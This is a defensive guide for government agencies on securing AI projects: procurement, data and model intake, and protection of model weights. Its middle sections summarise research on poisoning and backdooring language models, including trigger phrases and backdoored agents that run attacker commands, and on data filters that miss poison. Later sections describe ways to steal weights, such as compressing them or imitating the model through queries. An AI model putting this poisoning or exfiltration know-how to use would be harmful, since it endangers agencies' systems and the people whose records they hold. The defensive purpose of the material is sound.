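An agency that rents a cloud can inherit some of its controls. This means that the provider operates them and the agency relies on the provider's evidence. The exact split depends on the service, and an agency that rents bare machines has more to do than one that rents a finished application. For an environment like project B's, it might look like this:

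| Area | The provider's part | The agency's part |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Guards, locks, disposal of old disks | Choosing a service approved for its data |
| Software | Fixing the cloud's own software | Fixing the team's code, libraries and notebooks |
| Accounts | Supplying login tools | Deciding who gets access, and removing it |
| Data | Supplying encryption | Switching it on, guarding keys, limiting what staff upload |
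| Monitoring | Watching the infrastructure | Watching what its own users and programs do |

FedRAMP is meant to spare each agency from examining the provider's part from scratch. Before it started in 2011, agencies vetted the same services separately and sometimes interpreted the rules differently. Under FedRAMP, a provider hires an accredited outside firm to assess its service against the federal standard. In the route many agencies have used, one agency then does its own review and approves the service, and FedRAMP reviews the evidence, which other agencies can then reuse.

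The American news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2026 that this process had failed for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved the service in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data travelled and where the system encrypted it. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still didn't have what they needed, and FedRAMP ended the talks in October 2023.

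A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence" in judging its overall security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway that December, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because so much of the government was already using it. Agencies had been free to deploy the service during the review, and by the end a refusal would have disrupted those that had done so.

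ProPublica also criticised the practice of letting companies choose and pay their own assessors. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, admitted privately that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet and said Microsoft had supplied every required diagram. Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, said the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations.

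An assessor paid by the company it assesses may lose the next contract if it criticises that company too openly. FedRAMP itself had encouraged assessment firms to pass on in private what they wouldn't put in a report. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, so the arrangement doesn't prove that any particular assessment is wrong. An earlier ProPublica investigation found that the Defense Department relies on assessors paid in the same way. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents the arrangement as a warning for agencies now adopting AI.

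GSA also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Agencies have to judge that themselves, and many lack the staff to do it. Project B's owner can at least read the assessor's findings on the services the project will use and ask for a diagram of where claimants' records will travel. The records should stay out of the cloud until the owner is satisfied with both, because it is much harder to leave a provider once it holds them.

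### How contractor certification works

FedRAMP covers cloud services. For contractors' own systems, the Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. At Level 1, contractors with basic contract information check themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 is for controlled information and uses the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, the contractor either assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements and a government assessment.

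The Pentagon intended outside assessments to catch failures like those at the two contractors audited in 2020, but it halted their wider introduction in July 2026. Even a certified contractor would need further checks for AI work. SP 800-171 mainly covers confidentiality, so a labelling firm could meet it and still be poorly protected against someone altering the labels. Contractors also pay their own assessors under CMMC, so ProPublica's criticism of FedRAMP applies there too.

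The agency can avoid some of this by having the contractor's staff work inside the agency's own environment. Project B's labellers could log in to the agency's platform and see one record at a time, with no way to download the full set. The agency would have to manage more accounts, but it would have one fewer copy of the data to protect.

### Contract terms

When work happens on a contractor's system, the agency can usually enforce only what the contract requires. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions and 44 related contracts and agreements at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. It chose the cases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, but officials at all four agencies and at the Department of Commerce reported difficulties with data rights and testing.

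The US disaster agency, FEMA, bought a system that assessed storm damage from aerial images. FEMA hadn't obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it couldn't share the results with other federal bodies or the states. Officials on Maven, which then belonged to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, held a two-day meeting about data rights with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training. Some officials on the more established programmes thought owning the data mattered more than owning the algorithm.

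To meet a deadline for a tool that helped local communities plan for disasters, FEMA used an existing contract whose terms didn't allow it to require testing after the award. At Veterans Affairs, officials working on a system for assessing benefit claims, similar to project B, found that the department's standard security clauses were out of date and had to write better ones. Sometimes vendors supplied AI that the agency hadn't required. For example, GSA bought maintenance-tracking software, and the vendor included a chatbot.

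The US Office of Management and Budget requires contract terms on the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one vendor. It also advises agencies to test AI on data that the vendor can't see and that closely resembles what the system will process in use. If project B's contractor had already seen the test claims, a high score might mean only that the model had learned the answers.

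A contract for project B would need at least these terms:

| Term | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The agency owns the records, labels and fine-tuned weights, and may share the results |
| Use of data | The contractor may not train its other models on the agency's data |
| Deletion | When the contractor must return or delete every copy, including backups and checkpoints, and how it proves this |
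| Inspection | The agency or its auditor may examine the systems and test the model, before the award and afterwards |
| Incident notice | How many hours the contractor has to report a suspected breach, and which logs it must keep |
| Subcontractors | Who else may handle the data, from which countries, and under the same terms |
| Exit | The formats in which the agency gets its data and model back, and help with the move |

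The term on subcontractors should also cover the provider's own support staff. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from ProPublica that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to service the department's sensitive cloud systems, although the department allowed only US citizens to do such work. The security plan Microsoft had given the department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had told officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

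Ownership of fine-tuned weights is often the hardest term to negotiate. A contractor that starts from its own commercial model will be reluctant to hand over a file that contains most of that model. The agency could accept a licence instead, as long as the contractor keeps the fine-tuned version separate, does not offer it to other customers and deletes it when the contract ends.

None of the four agencies in GAO's review required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI, so an office that worked out a good contract clause had no routine way to pass it on. Veterans Affairs had dropped one suicide-prevention tool without documenting the lessons, although it was buying several others for the same purpose. GAO recommended that the agencies start collecting lessons, including contract clauses, and submit them to a shared government library, and all four agreed.

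## Checking the data, models and software brought into the environment

A supplier can send a bad file even if its contract obliges it to look after the ministry's data. In one week, project B might take in labels from its contractor, a language model from a public website and updates to forty code libraries. Any of them could carry an attack into the cloud that holds claimants' records. Under an intake procedure, everything comes in through one entry point, where staff check it before engineers can use it.

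### The intake procedure

1. An engineer requests an item and says what it is for. The security officer checks that its source is on the project's approved list, or decides whether to add the source.
2. Staff download the item to a holding area, which is a set of machines with no access to the project's data, models or keys.
3. They use the item's hash and digital signature, both explained below, to check that it is the file the supplier published.
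4. Automatic tools scan it for malicious code, known flaws and signs of tampering.
5. A person examines whatever the tools flagged, along with a sample of what they passed.
6. Staff record the item's origin, version and hash, who approved it, and which projects will use it.
7. They copy it to an internal store that engineers can read but not change.
8. If the item later turns out to be bad, staff use the record to find and withdraw every copy and every model built from it.

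The checking procedure fails if engineers can still download data, models or software directly from the internet, because someone in a hurry will do so. The ministry has to block direct downloads and make the official process quick enough that people don't look for a way around it.

Withdrawing data is harder than withdrawing software. Deleting a bad dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so the team has to return to a checkpoint from before the data arrived or train the model again. Either is possible only if the team kept the checkpoint and recorded which data went into each training run.

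*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), sets out a much stricter version of this procedure. It is written for companies whose models the most capable states might try to steal, a threat that corresponds to the top level of RAND's five-level scale. Incoming data goes to a holding area physically separate from internal systems and leaves only after automatic screening. People then review what the screening quarantined, or a sample if there is too much. The draft still describes reliable detection of malicious data as an open research problem and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

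Project C could reasonably copy much of that design. For project A, one spare machine that the university wipes after each use might be enough, as long as staff still check the images for tampering.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but altering one pixel in a satellite image changes about half the bits in its hash. Building a different file with the same hash should take far more computing power than anyone has. If project A's team calculates the same hash that the satellite operator published, the team has the operator's file.

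The comparison is worthless if an intruder controls the operator's web page, because the intruder can replace both the image and the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this. The operator keeps a private key secret, uses it to sign the file's hash, and publishes a matching public key with which anyone can check the signature. An intruder who alters the file can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The team must get the public key by a route the intruder doesn't control, such as the contract.

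*AI Data Security*, the joint guidance from NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and their partners, recommends signing the original data, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and keeping a log that people can add entries to but not remove them from. Before each training run, the team checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. If someone altered project B's labels on the agency's server overnight, training would not start in the morning.

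A valid signature does not show that the data was sound when someone signed it. A dishonest labeller can mark fraudulent claims as correct and then sign the batch.

A hash can detect one of two known attacks on web data but not the other. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a team that downloads one gets whatever is at those addresses at the time. An attacker can buy addresses that have lapsed and change the pictures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners put the cost of effective poisoning at about $1,000 for many such datasets and as little as $60 in some cases. Hashes of the pictures made when the list was new would reveal the change. The other attack exploits the fact that Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times. Someone can insert false text shortly before a copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to correct it. The hash of that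 copy will match because the false text was there from the start.

The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. A supplier that has barely checked could truthfully certify this, because it covers only known problems, so the ministry should also ask how the supplier checked and what it found. For organisations that can't do their own checks, the agencies advise against using web-crawled data until better ways of establishing trust exist.

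### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

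The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. A successfully poisoned model would produce nonsense after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size when it used 250 documents, but 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it.

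Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. These results undercut the joint guidance's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. However, further training on clean text alone, after the poisoned data, slowly weakened a backdoor in one of the team's experiments.

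The figure of 250 documents may not apply to every model or attack. Anthropic itself says that producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex aims, such as planting faults in code. The team didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle.

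That obstacle may be easy to overcome in a government project. The figure of 250 comes from language models and wouldn't apply to a model that scores benefit claims, but one of the contractor's employees could enter 250 false labels in a day.

### Later results on reach and survival

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they examined. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the software that extracts text from web pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three gives

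0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, which automated posting could manage. The estimate treats every page with comments as one where the attacker can post, so the true rate is probably lower.

It is less clear whether poisoned data still affects a model after later training. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to make models prefer one company over its rival, then trained them on clean data to act as assistants. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million.

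In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. In the most effective version, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. In a less effective version, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced the largest agent's rate from 20% to 1.4%.

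The two studies' findings on size may differ because retaining a mild preference is different from retaining a fixed response to a trigger. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that an attack with serious consequences needs considerably more than 250 documents to work reliably. Their most worrying finding for an intake team is that poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. A ministry that checks only a downloaded model's performance would not learn whether it contains a backdoor.

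Someone reading the data can also miss that it has been poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to admire a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour it. Eleven defences applied to the data failed to stop the attack reliably, including one that rewrote every answer and another that used exact knowledge of how the attack worked.

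In this case the percentage of poisoned examples did matter. A set with 2,000 poisoned out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so adding clean data from elsewhere would dilute the effect. That is a good reason not to buy a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier.

### What filters and reviewers can catch

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, plus a language model acting as a judge, on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most settings caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary, relevant training material.

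Filters for images with captions can do much better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one that caught 98.4% of the poison on average, while discarding 5.4% of the clean data. Suppose project A ran it on a million captioned images, 250 of them poisoned, and it performed as well as in the tests. It would catch about 246 and miss four. It would also flag nearly 54,000 good images, and reviewing every flagged image for half a minute would take about 450 hours. The team would probably discard them all unreviewed, which could hurt the model if the filter tended to reject images of unusual floods.

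Reading a random sample is also a weak defence against rare poison. If a reviewer reads *n* documents from a set in which a fraction *f* is poisoned, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 12,000, and would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

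Sampling works better for project B's labels because the agency can check the answers. Its own caseworkers could relabel 2% of the records without seeing the contractor's labels. A labeller who disagrees with them unusually often is careless, dishonest or seeing something the caseworkers missed. But a labeller who falsifies labels for only one rare type of claim might still go undetected.

The team can also examine the model after training. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning a trained model sometimes revealed the poisoning, though less often when a password activated the poisoned behavior. Because no check catches everything, knowing who made and handled the data is at least as useful as scanning it.

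### Bringing in less personal data

The intake stage is also the best time to decide how much personal data a project needs, because engineers can't leak data they never receive. Project B's model doesn't need names or bank account numbers, so the agency can drop those columns with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining records still aren't anonymous, because a date of birth, a postcode and a payment history may be enough to identify someone.

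Masking the remaining values goes further, but it can remove connections the model is supposed to learn, and the damage may not be obvious. If the agency shuffles incomes among the claimants, for example, the overall spread of incomes stays the same, but the connection between a person's income and an incorrect payment disappears. A more careful method preserves such connections, but the more it preserves, the easier it becomes to recognise a real person.

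Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. For any possible result, it requires that

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same with the two swapped. The number ε, called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.11.

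To publish a count under this rule, a statistician can add random noise with a typical size of about 1.4/ε, which is 14 when ε is 0.1. That hardly matters for a city with 40,000 claimants, but it makes the figure for a village with 12 claimants useless. Training a model similarly involves adding noise at each step, so accuracy tends to fall most for small groups and rare cases. The noise also limits what someone can learn about the training data from the finished model.

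Synthetic data consists of invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones. It is useful for writing and testing code, since an engineer can print twenty synthetic claimants in a notebook without exposing anybody. It is less suitable for training project B's final model. If a type of fraud occurs in one claim in 10,000, a set of 100,000 real records contains about ten examples. The program that generates the synthetic records may miss the pattern, so the model never learns it. It may also copy those ten people's records almost exactly, which means the data isn't really synthetic. If an outside supplier's model wrote the records, they could also carry the kind of hidden influence that Draganov and colleagues demonstrated.

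Another option is federated learning, which leaves the data where it is. Each office trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central system combines. This avoids making a large central copy of the data, but each office can tamper with the model, and the ministry can't inspect the records behind a suspicious change.

Project B's engineers could write the code with synthetic records, test it on masked ones, and use real records only for the final training, after removing unnecessary columns.

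### Model files that can run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but files in one common format, pickle, can also run code. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out when someone loads the file. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the machine. An engineer who loads a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code, even if they never use the model.

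The pickle format is still widespread. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained pickle models. Popular repositories were those with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Researchers have found malicious pickle models on the site that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

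Kellas and colleagues tested two kinds of defence on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Scanners look for functions listed as dangerous, while restricted loaders open the model file but allow only functions listed as safe.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
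| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

The scanners missed attacks that used functions or methods nobody had thought to list. The loaders let nothing harmful through but rejected many good models. Users who can't open a model they need may turn the protection off, and some library developers have turned it off for them. PickleBall is the researchers' own tool, and a skilled attacker might still find a way to combine the functions it allows. Even so, a restricted loader is the safer choice for a ministry, which can usually find another model if one won't open.

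A format that can't contain instructions avoids the problem altogether. *Safetensors*, a page from PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, describes a file with a short header followed by raw numbers, neither of which the computer runs. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let such a file run code, and the developers fixed the smaller faults the auditors found. Hugging Face, which created the format, moved the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

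The ministry should accept only safetensors or a similar format wherever it can. If a model exists only as a pickle file, staff can convert it in the holding area, on a machine they wipe afterwards, because converting the file means opening it. Many repositories offer both formats, so staff should also check that the pickle copy doesn't come in with the safe one.

A safe file format such as safetensors protects the computer that loads a model, but the model's weights can still contain a backdoor. The developer's signature doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since it proves only that the developer released those weights. Some models also need their own program code to run, and staff have to check that code like any other software.

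### Software packages and component lists

A small AI project that needs ten code libraries may end up with two hundred, because each library depends on others that are installed with it. A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records all of them with their versions. DoD's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends similar records for models and for the datasets used to train them. When a library is reported to be unsafe, the security officer can use the component list to find out in minutes which projects use it, instead of having someone search every machine. The list does not make the libraries themselves safe.

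In the Lazarus Group's 2025 campaign, hackers posing as recruiters got programmers to install malicious packages. Signatures would have been little help, because the hackers had written the packages and could have signed them. An approved list would have kept an unknown author's package out of a government environment if programmers couldn't install software any other way. Once installed, the package could have copied every key on the machine, so the team would have had to rebuild the machine, replace the keys and check what anyone had done with them, rather than just delete the package. The component list would have shown where else the package was installed.

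Attackers also take over respected packages and release malicious new versions. Engineers can guard against this by recording the exact version and hash of each library, so the environment installs the same file every time until someone approves a change. A ministry can also wait a week before accepting a routine new version, which gives other users time to discover problems.

Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested, signed and approved programs to run near the most valuable weights, and would ban notebooks there. This would remove many opportunities for an attacker, but would make it very hard for analysts on project C to explore their data. The draft lets people run experimental code elsewhere on the protected network, in confined machines with few privileges.

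### Installing security fixes in time

Waiting a week to install an update is sensible when it adds a feature, but dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI speeds up both this comparison and the search for new flaws, so Britain's NCSC now advises installing fixes within hours.

The surge in newly found flaws in 2026 adds pressure of its own, even if each one is no more dangerous than before. The average number of unfixed flaws in an environment is

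L = λ × W

where λ is the rate at which new fixes arrive and W is the average time the team takes to install one. Suppose an environment needs 40 critical fixes a year and the team takes 20 days over each. On a typical day, about 2.2 critical flaws are open (40 ÷ 365 × 20). If the number of fixes doubles, so does the number of open flaws, to 4.4. The team has to work twice as fast just to stay where it was.

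An urgent fix therefore needs a faster route through the intake procedure. Staff should still check its signature and scan it, which takes minutes, but they can skip the waiting period and immediately test it on a copy of the environment. They also need a way to undo the fix if it breaks something. DoD advises teams to freeze the version of a model in live use and delay updates until they have retested it. That is good advice for models, whose behaviour can change subtly, but teams shouldn't apply it to the web server that the model runs on.

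Offline environments such as project C's usually get fixes late. Staff have to download each fix on a connected machine, check it, carry it across on approved media and install it by hand. One fix may require newer versions of several other libraries, and if someone forgets one, staff have to repeat the whole process. If the ministry makes one transfer a month and spends five days on checks, a fix waits 20 days on average, 15 for the transfer and five for the checks. With a daily transfer and one day of checks, the average would be a day and a half. The work also needs people, and DoD lists the expertise and upkeep that offline systems require among their main drawbacks.

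Being offline makes many flaws harder to exploit, but not those in programs that open incoming files. A malicious image or document can exploit such a flaw as soon as an analyst opens it, even on a machine with no connection. Project C's team should fix those programs first, along with the scanners in the holding area, which open every file that arrives. It can also remove unused software so that there is less to patch.

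## Protecting model weights and limiting what can leave the environment

Besides the intake procedure, which controls what enters an environment, other controls limit what can leave it. The finished model is often the most compact thing to steal. How strict the outbound controls should be depends on what a thief would gain, which varies greatly between models.

### What a stolen model is worth

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Someone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the result of that spending and, by RAND's estimate, can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer can't see how the thief uses the copy or block dangerous requests to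 it.

Very few ministries train models on this scale, but more of them may host one. American defence officials plan to offer the most advanced commercial models on their secret networks. Any network that stores the weights of such a model is a valuable target for theft by foreign states, even if the agency uses the model only for routine work such as summarising minutes.

RAND points out that keeping particular copies of a model secret is pointless once the developer has released the weights, because anyone can download them. The agency still has to prevent anyone from altering its own copy.

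Most agency models are somewhere in between. Suppose project C's analysts fine-tuned a downloadable model on intelligence reports. A thief could download the original for free, so would gain only what the fine-tuning added, which may include passages from the reports. Project B's model may have cost a few thousand pounds to train, but a gang that can test false claims on a private copy might make that much in a week. The cost of training is therefore a poor guide to how well an agency should protect a model.

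Some of a model's value can also leak without the file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the know-how behind AI systems, which exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads and can be passed on in a brief conversation. Limits on file transfers would not stop a caseworker from telling a fraudster which three details lead project B's model to flag a case, and that would give away much of what the weights would reveal.

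### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each group. Each level describes what a system needs to stop that group, and includes everything in the levels below it.

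| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | A second login factor, access logs, automatic screen locks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, managed encryption keys, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
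| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, hardware-protected computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone inside, eight independent layers |

The lower levels are demanding for ordinary government offices. Four of the six defence projects that auditors visited in 2020 had weak passwords, no second login factor or screens that failed to lock in time, so they would not have met SL1.

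SL3 includes the requirements of NIST SP 800-171, the standard for American contractors, and SL4 includes those of FedRAMP High, but each is only one of many requirements at its level. So an agency that cites its cloud's FedRAMP High approval has not shown that its weights are safe from state hackers.

For a benefits agency, the biggest gap between levels may be between SL2 and SL3. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A fraud gang would probably find it easier to bribe someone on project B than to break into its cloud.

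The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has publicly tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop. RAND said in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5 and that one would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

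### What the draft SL5 standard would require

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues tries to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into specific requirements. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is mainly intended for AI companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

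The company would keep its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, smaller closed areas called weight enclaves would hold the weights and the machines that need to read them. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and the company could not connect two enclaves directly over a network. Researchers elsewhere on the isolated network could send a model questions and receive answers, but the connection would be too slow to carry the model itself.

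The AI chips would enforce the rule that only signed programs can run in an enclave, so an intruder who took over the computer around a chip still couldn't run a new program on it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get the weights out. They suggest having the chip's built-in software accept only approved sequences of operations, or merging many small operations into larger ones that reviewers can check as a whole. It isn't clear that either method would work for everyday training and research.

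Two people would have to approve any sensitive operation on the weights or their encryption keys. A system can enforce this by splitting a key between them, so that neither can use it alone. This protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen password, but not against two people who collude or a colleague who approves every request without reading it. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

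Vetting would have five tiers, based on how close a person's job brings them to the weights. Everyone would fill in a detailed background form, and people in the top two tiers would also be interviewed. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Staff in the third tier and above would have to report foreign contacts, and the few custodians of the weights would accept restrictions on their next job.

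The rooms would follow American rules for handling top-level intelligence. They would have shielding against radio signals, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Nobody could bring in a wireless device. At least two people with top-tier vetting would have to be present at all times, and everyone else, including fourth-tier staff, would need an escort.

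The draft leaves several important questions open:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
- Can encryption protect a long-distance link against the strongest states, or must large files travel on physical disks? If they must, training one model across several sites may be impractical.
- How slow should the connection out of an enclave be?
- Will suitable chips be available in time?
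- Does it mean much if a company certifies its own building?

A government is better placed than a company to address some of these. Project C's ministry can use official security clearances, government-inspected buildings and encryption equipment that private firms can't normally buy. It has no such advantage with chips, because it buys them from the same manufacturers as everyone else.

### What is proportionate for the three projects

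Most government AI systems need far less protection than SL5 provides. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists much less demanding measures for the design stage of ordinary AI systems.

| Area | RAND's baseline | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate segments, firewalls, intrusion detection | No outside connections |
| Training and weights | Only people in authorised roles can start or change training | Two people approve sensitive operations on the weights |
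| Staff | Access only to what the job needs, regular training | Five tiers of vetting, with closer monitoring at each |
| Buildings | Badges, guards, cameras, 90 days of entry records | Shielded rooms, with two top-tier staff always present |
| Software | Packages from vetted sources | Only tested, signed programs near the weights |

The baseline controls are good ordinary security, and several appear in the common minimum proposed earlier for every project. They are not graded by the kind of attacker they can stop, so a ministry can't use them to tell when it needs more protection.

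For project A, the baseline is enough. Anyone with enough computing power and time could train a similar flood model from the same public images, so the university gains little by hiding the weights and might as well publish them. It should spend the effort on controlling who can change the model and on keeping a clean copy. The weights would need more than baseline protection if the team trained a new version on the list of households that need help to evacuate.

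Project B needs roughly SL2, plus some protection against insiders from SL3. The agency should run the model behind an interface that returns only a score for each claim, and let only a few people read the weights file. Requiring two people to approve copying the weights or a large batch of records would add little work, since neither should happen often. Moving the project to an isolated network would make it much harder to run and would not protect against a bribed employee.

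Foreign intelligence services would be interested in project C, so SL4 is a reasonable starting point. The project's classified enclave already provides an isolated network, vetted staff and a guarded building. It may lack AI-specific controls, such as a separate store for weights that lets analysts query the model but not copy the weights. Custom chips and shielded equipment racks would be hard to justify for a fine-tuned public model whose training reports are stored on ordinary servers in the same room. The ministry would have to reconsider if a supplier installed a frontier model there.

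### How long it takes to send a model out

One measure in both RAND's SL4 and the draft SL5 standard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The idea is that a thief who has defeated every other control still needs so long to send the weights out that someone will notice. The time in seconds is

t = 8 × N × b ÷ R

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes that store each one, and R is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), a common speed for an office network, it would take 8,000 seconds to send. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), it would take a thousand times as long.

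| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 500 billion parameters | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| Model with 100 million parameters | 200 MB | 2 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Adapter with 20 million parameters | 40 MB | Under a second | 5 minutes |

An adapter is a small file that stores only the changes made by some kinds of fine-tuning. If project C's analysts used an adapter to fine-tune a publicly downloadable model, a thief would need to steal only the adapter and could download the model itself from the internet.

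The limit works well for the largest model but does very little for the smaller ones, which are the sizes many agencies build. To make the theft of a 7-billion-parameter model take 93 days, the ministry would have to cut the connection to about 14,000 bits per second. At roughly 32 bits per token of plain text, all the analysts would then share about 440 tokens a second, compared with about 31,000 under a limit of 1 Mbit/s.

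Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it, and that other controls are necessary where it isn't. The assumption doesn't hold for Project A, where a single detailed flood map might take up 100 MB, half the size of a small model. At 1 Mbit/s, the map would take 13 minutes to reach the rescue service.

The times in the table are not guaranteed, even for large models. A thief could store each parameter in half a byte instead of two, with some loss of quality, which would cut 93 days to 23. Someone could also carry the file out on a pocket-sized disk, or ask the model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers. A 93-day delay also helps only if someone checks the traffic during that time.

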